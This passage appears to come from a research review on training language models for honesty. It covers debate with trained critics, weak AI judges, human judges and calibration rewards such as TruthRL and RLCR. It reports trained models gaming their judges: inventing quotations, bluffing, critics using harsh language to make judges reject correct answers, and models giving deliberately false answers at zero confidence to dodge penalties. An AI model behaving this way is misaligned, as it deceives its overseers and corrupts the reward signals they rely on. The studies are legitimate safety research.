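The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and true labels ((74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45). The gain of about two points is modest, but the comparison favors the judge alone because the researchers used the true answers to find each peak. A developer who needs a judge wouldn't have those answers and could easily train past the peak without noticing, so staying near it matters more than the extra two points.

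Slower training may explain some of the difference. For debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions, so she had less opportunity to learn to fool the judge. The results also come from only three runs with the judge alone, four with a critic and one with true labels.

They also checked for the cycles that self-play can produce, by matching each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%. After that, neither clearly improved, and there was no sign of cycling.

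### Why the critiques had a word limit

Bob's critiques were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and he lost reward for exceeding the limit. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe longer criticism. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players. But a word limit also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle error.

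Instructions worked poorly in place of the limit. The standard prompt told Bob to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because he earned more when Alice lost. A prompt that told him to argue against Alice from the start led to the same behavior. By the end, he either pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether numbers had to be real.

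The reward also overrode instructions to give wrong answers. When Alice's prompt included them, her accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the usual peak, because correct solutions won more often. This is a mild test, since a dishonest goal learned in earlier training might be harder to change than one set by a prompt.

### Weaker judges, and two solutions without a critic

To test a less capable judge, the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then relied mostly on bluffing. He invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. A critic still helped, but letting Alice reply to Bob, which had made no difference with the stronger judge, helped more. With the reply, her accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. Her replies were also flawed as arguments,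 since she learned to use capital letters and accuse Bob of errors.

In another preliminary experiment, the judge compared two of Alice's solutions to the same problem, and the one it preferred earned 1 while the other earned 0. Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge assessed single solutions. Both solutions came from a model that was learning to please the judge, and neither pointed out errors in the other. A critic points out possible errors for the judge to check. The critic apparently also had to keep learning, because runs with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone.

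Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges are so easy to exploit because a trick that fools the judge on one problem tends to work on others, while a mathematical method may apply to only a few. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones widened much more when rewards came from true labels than when they came from the judge.

Their last experiment shows a limit on what a critic can do. They trained Bob alone, using true labels. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too unlikely to change its verdict.

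### When critics talk the judge out of correct answers

A concurrent project by Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau (2026) seems at first to contradict this result. They also trained a proposer and a critic on math problems with a weaker judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, ending between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained with true labels. But the judge became less accurate, increasingly rejecting correct answers, because the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, the critic sometimes called the solution correct at first and then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

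The proposer can improve even while the judge gets worse, because its training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. Suppose 80% of its answers are right, and the critic's attacks change the judge's verdicts like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 5% |
| Reward gap in favor of right answers | 0.50 | 0.25 |
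| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 43% |

The judge is now wrong more than half the time, but a right answer still earns 0.25 more than a wrong one. Wells and colleagues used a group average as the baseline, which canceled out the general fall in rewards. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, this difference would fall to zero and the proposer would stop learning.

This exploitation therefore harms the proposer less than the kind Kenton and colleagues found with the judge alone. In that case, Alice learned to make wrong answers acceptable to the judge, which directly reduces the advantage of being right. But if developers want to use the judge's verdicts as well as the proposer's answers, a judge that rejects most correct answers is a serious failure.

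Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues used the easier MATH benchmark, and their starting model could already solve and judge most of the problems, so it had less to gain from learning mathematics. Their critic also spoke last and had no comparably tight length limit. When Kenton and colleagues left their critic unrestricted, it also dominated the game.

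### Earlier debate training

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that debate training can improve a judge's verdicts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model debated questions about short stories, and the judge could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. One debater had to defend the correct answer and the other a wrong one, so the training couldn't teach the model to choose correct answers. The experiment tested only whether better debaters help the judge find the truth.

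They trained the model with a form of DPO, rewarding speeches that raised the judge's confidence in the debater's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had trained on human verdicts. It was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the initial ones. *Consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent, produced no such gain.

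After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer and mostly repeated itself. The debaters that won most often with the original judge also won most often when a different model judged. This was much less true of the consultants, which suggests that consultancy training taught tricks that worked mainly on the original judge.

In experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, the debaters' replies to each other seemed to matter little. Averaged over training, the judge was right 68% of the time after reading one consultant, 75% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and 77% after a debate. Most of the improvement over a single consultant therefore came from reading both sides. They found little evidence in this setting for the mechanism in the original debate proposal, in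 which one debater refutes the other's lie.

### When debate helps a weaker model judge

Quotations help a judge that can't read the story, but it is less clear whether debate helps a judge that can see everything but reasons less well. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using five pairs of models without training them. The stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic, also played by the stronger model, agreed or disagreed. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table gives the change in the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy. Macro-F1 weights right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

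| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

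The solve rates in the last two columns don't predict the gain. The first pair has a smaller gap in solving ability than the second, but only the first benefited. (With a simpler prompt, its gain was 7.3 points.) The gain depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, and whether the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic and judge were about equally good at recognizing correct solutions, and the judge checked much less on its own once it had a critique to read. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

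Where debate helped, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is the more useful kind of improvement for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards an error.

Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference to these judges, although Alice's reply helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge. Training may explain this, because a critic that has never trained against the judge has had no chance to learn which bluffs work, so a reply has less to correct.

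### Human judges and AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people across five experiments. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, such as whether there are safety concerns about mirror life, and another copy argued for a false one. About half the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one. They chose between the two statements before and after reading the debate.

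| Judges | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, after consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

Results for the AI judges were mixed, and in most settings debate brought them no comparable gain. They had less room to improve because they already knew most of the answers. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit for people carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance.

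In the earlier calculation, training favors honesty whenever w exceeds 50%, so 57.6% is just enough. But that figure is an average over topics, and the debaters had not been trained to persuade these judges. A model trained on human verdicts could learn which false statements people tend to believe, much as RLHF made wrong answers more convincing in Jiaxin Wen and colleagues' experiments.

Combining several people's verdicts gave better results. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the question was riskier. In groups of similar AI judges, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, even when the judges with the correct answer were more confident. Diverse groups showed the opposite pattern.

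### Both debaters expect to win

For its confidence to be useful, a debater also needs to know when its own case is weak. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested this in 60 debates on policy questions between ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. They prompted the models to debate but did not train them to. Each model gave three speeches and privately stated its chance of winning after each one.

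Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' probabilities of winning should average 50%, and a higher average shows overconfidence regardless of who won. The average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and rose to 83.3% by the end, even though each model had by then read the other side's objections. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at least 75% confident of winning.

When each model debated a copy of itself and knew that its opponent was equally capable, average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%, so the increase wasn't simply due to expecting a weaker opponent. When the prompt also stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence started at 50.0% but rose to 57.1% by the end.

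These figures are about confidence in winning, not in being right, and policy questions often have no correct answer. Prasad and Nguyen's results also can't show whether debate training would reduce the problem or worsen it. But in the game Irving and colleagues proposed, debaters are rewarded based only on the verdict, so they gain nothing by recognizing that they are about to lose. In prover–estimator debate, by contrast, Bob loses reward whenever Alice can show that his probabilities are too high or too low.

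## Correctness rewards, guessing and calibration

Replacing the judge with a perfect verifier would prevent false answers from winning by being persuasive. But the usual correctness reward, though absolute, would still make guessing the best policy whenever a model is unsure, so the model would have no reason to admit that it doesn't know.

### Why guessing earns more than abstaining

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p on average, so it is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Subtracting a baseline b changes the expected rewards for guessing and abstaining to p − b and −b, which still differ by p.

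For example, a group of eight attempts at a hard question might contain one lucky guess, four wrong guesses and three abstentions. The mean reward is 0.125, so the lucky guess has an advantage of +0.875, and the wrong guesses and abstentions each have −0.125. On average, the five guesses have an advantage of +0.075, so training favors guessing over abstaining. Without the lucky guess, the group would produce no update. CoRPO's threshold doesn't help, because it also gives errors and abstentions the same score.

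The same reward also makes a model's samples agree more than its knowledge justifies. Suppose that on some kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model can't tell which is right. Giving A and B in those proportions earns an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while always giving A earns 0.60. The best policy is therefore to give A in every sample, so the samples agree 100% of the time even though they are right only 60% of the time.

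A correctness reward gives a right answer 1 whether the model states 60% or 99% confidence in it, so the reward neither encourages nor corrects overstated confidence.

### Kalai and colleagues on why models hallucinate

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the best-known version of the guessing argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

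"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, first to the stage where a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has barely seen. By the paper's analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to abstain, but developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks that reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a graded rubric that may still rate an abstention below an answer containing some false statements. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues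 conclude that adding more tests for hallucination will achieve little unless the main benchmarks change.

This argument is about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues don't test it by training models. They also acknowledge that RLHF and DPO have reduced some false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t). The expected score for answering is

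p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

| Chance of being right | t = 0, no penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

At t = 0.75, an answer with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, so the model should abstain. (The paper lists the penalty at this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

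Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Stating the threshold t matters because answering whenever p exceeds t is then the best policy at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model can be best under one penalty and a bold model under another.

### Training with a reward for abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea in training. It used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. For comparison, the researchers trained models with a right-or-wrong reward that treated abstentions as errors. The next table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over four sets of factual questions.

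| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents: before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| No documents: right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
| No documents: TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| With documents: before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| With documents: right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
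| With documents: TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |

The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention both with and without documents to search. Without documents, the model gave wrong answers to most of the questions it had previously declined. With documents, the reward reduced wrong answers because accuracy rose more than abstention fell. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, wrong answers with documents rose from 46.5% to 50.1%.

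TruthRL reduced wrong answers much further than the right-or-wrong reward did, but it also produced fewer right answers. Developers can adjust this trade-off by changing the reward for abstaining, as Wei and colleagues did in tests on one of the four question sets.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
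| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best, but they measure performance as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is exactly what that setting rewards. If the evaluation gave half a point for each abstention, a reward of +0.5 would score 51.6 and a reward of 0 would score 49.2.

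TruthRL also divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. On questions where the model either abstains or gives one particular answer, this division cancels the size of the penalty and returns the confidence threshold for answering to 50%. A developer who wants a stricter threshold would do better to leave the division out.

### Questions that have no answer

Another approach keeps the right-or-wrong reward but adds questions to which "I don't know" is the correct answer. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, had a model make such questions by editing competition problems, for example by deleting a number needed for the solution. Every prompt told the model being trained to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

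After ordinary correctness training, all four tested models refused fewer unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on a test set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%. When unanswerable problems replaced 10% of the training data, it refused 85% of the test set. It also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% after ordinary training, although it had trained only on math. Its accuracy on grade-school math fell from 90% to 85%. A smaller math model hardly learned to refuse until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%.

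The factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. The method teaches a model to notice when a problem is missing information, but it doesn't remove the incentive to guess when a question has an answer the model doesn't know. For example, guessing an obscure birthday still earns more reward than abstaining.

### Proper scoring rules and RLCR

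A model can answer and state how likely it is to be right, instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, the penalty is lowest on average when the stated confidence q equals the true probability p that the answer is right.

Not every sensible-looking rule is proper. Suppose the penalty is the gap between q and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and the true probability is 70%. Saying 70% costs 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 on average, while saying 100% costs only 0.30. Squaring the gap, as the Brier score does, fixes this, because the expected penalty becomes

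p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p.

Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracts this penalty from the ordinary correctness reward. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

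The expected reward for reporting honest confidence is therefore p², which rises with p, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and report its true probability. With honest reporting, an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average, and a guess with a 20% chance earns 0.04. Claiming 90% confidence in that guess lowers its expected reward to −0.45.

RLCR still rewards guessing more than giving up, since 0.04 is more than the zero earned by a wrong answer with zero confidence. But the guess comes with a low confidence score, so the user can decide whether to rely on it.

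Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show how such rewards relate to Kalai and colleagues' penalties. Suppose an examiner draws a threshold t at random and counts the model as answering only if q is above t. Averaging the score over many thresholds gives a proper scoring rule. If low thresholds are more likely, with density 2(1 − t), a right answer earns

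∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)²

and a wrong one loses

∫₀^q 2t dt = q².

These are exactly RLCR's rewards. A model that overstates its confidence answers at thresholds where it should abstain, and understating it causes the opposite error.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs to make many answers uncertain, then tested the model on the original HotpotQA and six other tasks.

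| | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. In a separate experiment on math, ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with correctness training, with almost no difference in accuracy. Changing the reward improved calibration much more than changing the instructions did. Telling the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

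An ECE of 0.21 on the other tasks is still high, and on unfamiliar questions the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

### Does correctness training make calibration worse?

On HotpotQA, the correctness reward lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model made fewer mistakes, not because its confidence became more informative. The trained model was overconfident, stating a confidence of 90–100% on almost every question while answering 63% correctly. When a model always claims near certainty, its ECE is about equal to its error rate, which here was 0.37. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the other tasks, where accuracy barely rose, ECE got worse.

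The effect also depends on the model. Damani and colleagues found that correctness training barely changed Qwen3-8B's calibration. Its ECE rose from 0.34 to 0.36 on HotpotQA and from 0.28 to 0.29 elsewhere.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured overconfidence by counting only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy. After they trained Qwen3-8B on math with GRPO, its average confidence on the 2024 AIME rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. In Tan and colleagues' comparison of eight rewards, the plain correctness reward produced the most overconfident models.

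Unlike Damani and colleagues, Ma and colleagues also found that RLCR reduced accuracy. They suggest that training for accuracy can conflict with training for calibration. If a model tends to be more confident in its right answers, making those answers more likely raises its average confidence, but an overconfident model needs to lower it. Their method, DCPO, avoids this conflict by training the reasoning only on correctness and the stated confidence only on calibration. Across five math benchmarks, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy, beat RLCR's by 4.3%, and reduced the original model's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128.

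RLCR seems to lower accuracy more on some tasks than on others. In Tan and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points on one set of math problems and made little difference on the other datasets.

Models also tend to state only a few confidence values, which hinders calibration because training rarely samples a better value to reinforce. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* addresses this by first using supervised training on confidence targets derived from the model's own sampled answers. This step improved calibration with several reinforcement-learning methods across 16 benchmarks.

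### When the confidence penalty is too large

Weighting the penalty too heavily can teach a model to be wrong on purpose. If the reward is correctness minus k times the squared gap, the best expected reward for an answer with probability p is

p − k × p(1 − p).

With k = 1, the expected reward for an honest attempt is p², which is never negative. With k = 2, it is negative whenever p is between 0 and 50%. At p = 30%, for example, it is 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12. The model does better by giving an answer it knows is false and stating zero confidence, which earns 0.

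Tan and colleagues observed this in training. The table shows accuracy on their version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
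| Squared penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the logarithmic penalty, honest attempts have a negative expected reward when p is below about 65%, and accuracy fell further. The relative loss was largest on hard questions, as the formula predicts. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

The incentive doesn't always take effect. On another math dataset, doubling the penalty barely changed accuracy, even on hard problems the model solved only about a third of the time. Damani and colleagues also trained a larger model on HotpotQA with the logarithmic penalty, and its accuracy fell only to 59.5%.

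A squared penalty on its own reduced accuracy to zero here but works well for forecasting. In Ye and colleagues' best run, it raised the share of events where the model's top choice was correct from 41.6% to 50.5% on one benchmark, with no separate reward for picking the right outcome. The difference is that a forecaster has to assign probabilities to a fixed set of outcomes. A model answering an open question chooses the statement its confidence refers to, so it can always choose one that is certain to be false.

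### Truth and confidence are separate requirements

Whether a signal refers to the truth and whether it penalizes misplaced confidence are separate questions.

| Training signal | Refers to the truth? | Penalizes misplaced confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | Yes | No |
| Penalty for wrong answers, none for abstaining | Yes | At one threshold |
| RLCR | Yes | At every level of confidence |
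| Preference between two answers | Only as far as the judge knows it | Only if the judge does |
| Squared penalty, scored against a judge's verdict or the model's majority answer | Only as far as the verdict or majority is right | Yes, but measured against that label |

The last row can produce a model that looks well calibrated but is confidently wrong. If a judge accepts 90% of false answers of a certain kind, the best policy is to give them with 90% confidence, which earns 0.9² = 0.81 on average. A model that learned to persuade the judge more often would earn more and state a higher confidence, and the scoring rule would treat it as honest. Noise in an answer key has a milder version of this effect, since the model learns the probability that its answer matches the key.

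Bereket and Leskovec found that a reward based on correctness, even with a proper scoring penalty, can still produce overconfidence if the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both left out this division.

Some tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence or giving advice that depends on a person's values, have no true answer to check against and no way to score confidence. A model could state how likely people are to approve of its answer, but that would measure approval rather than correctness. Other questions have a true answer that becomes known too late to use in training, such as whether a new drug will prove safe over 30 years. Still others have an answer that nobody knows how to check, such as whether an open conjecture is true when the model offers only an informal argument.

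Long factual answers fall in between. Tan and colleagues describe a method by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that has the model attach a confidence to each sentence, then scores that confidence against a grader's judgment of whether the sentence is factually correct. This makes proper scoring possible for a biography or a research summary, but the scores depend on the grader's checks and don't measure whether the answer left out something important.
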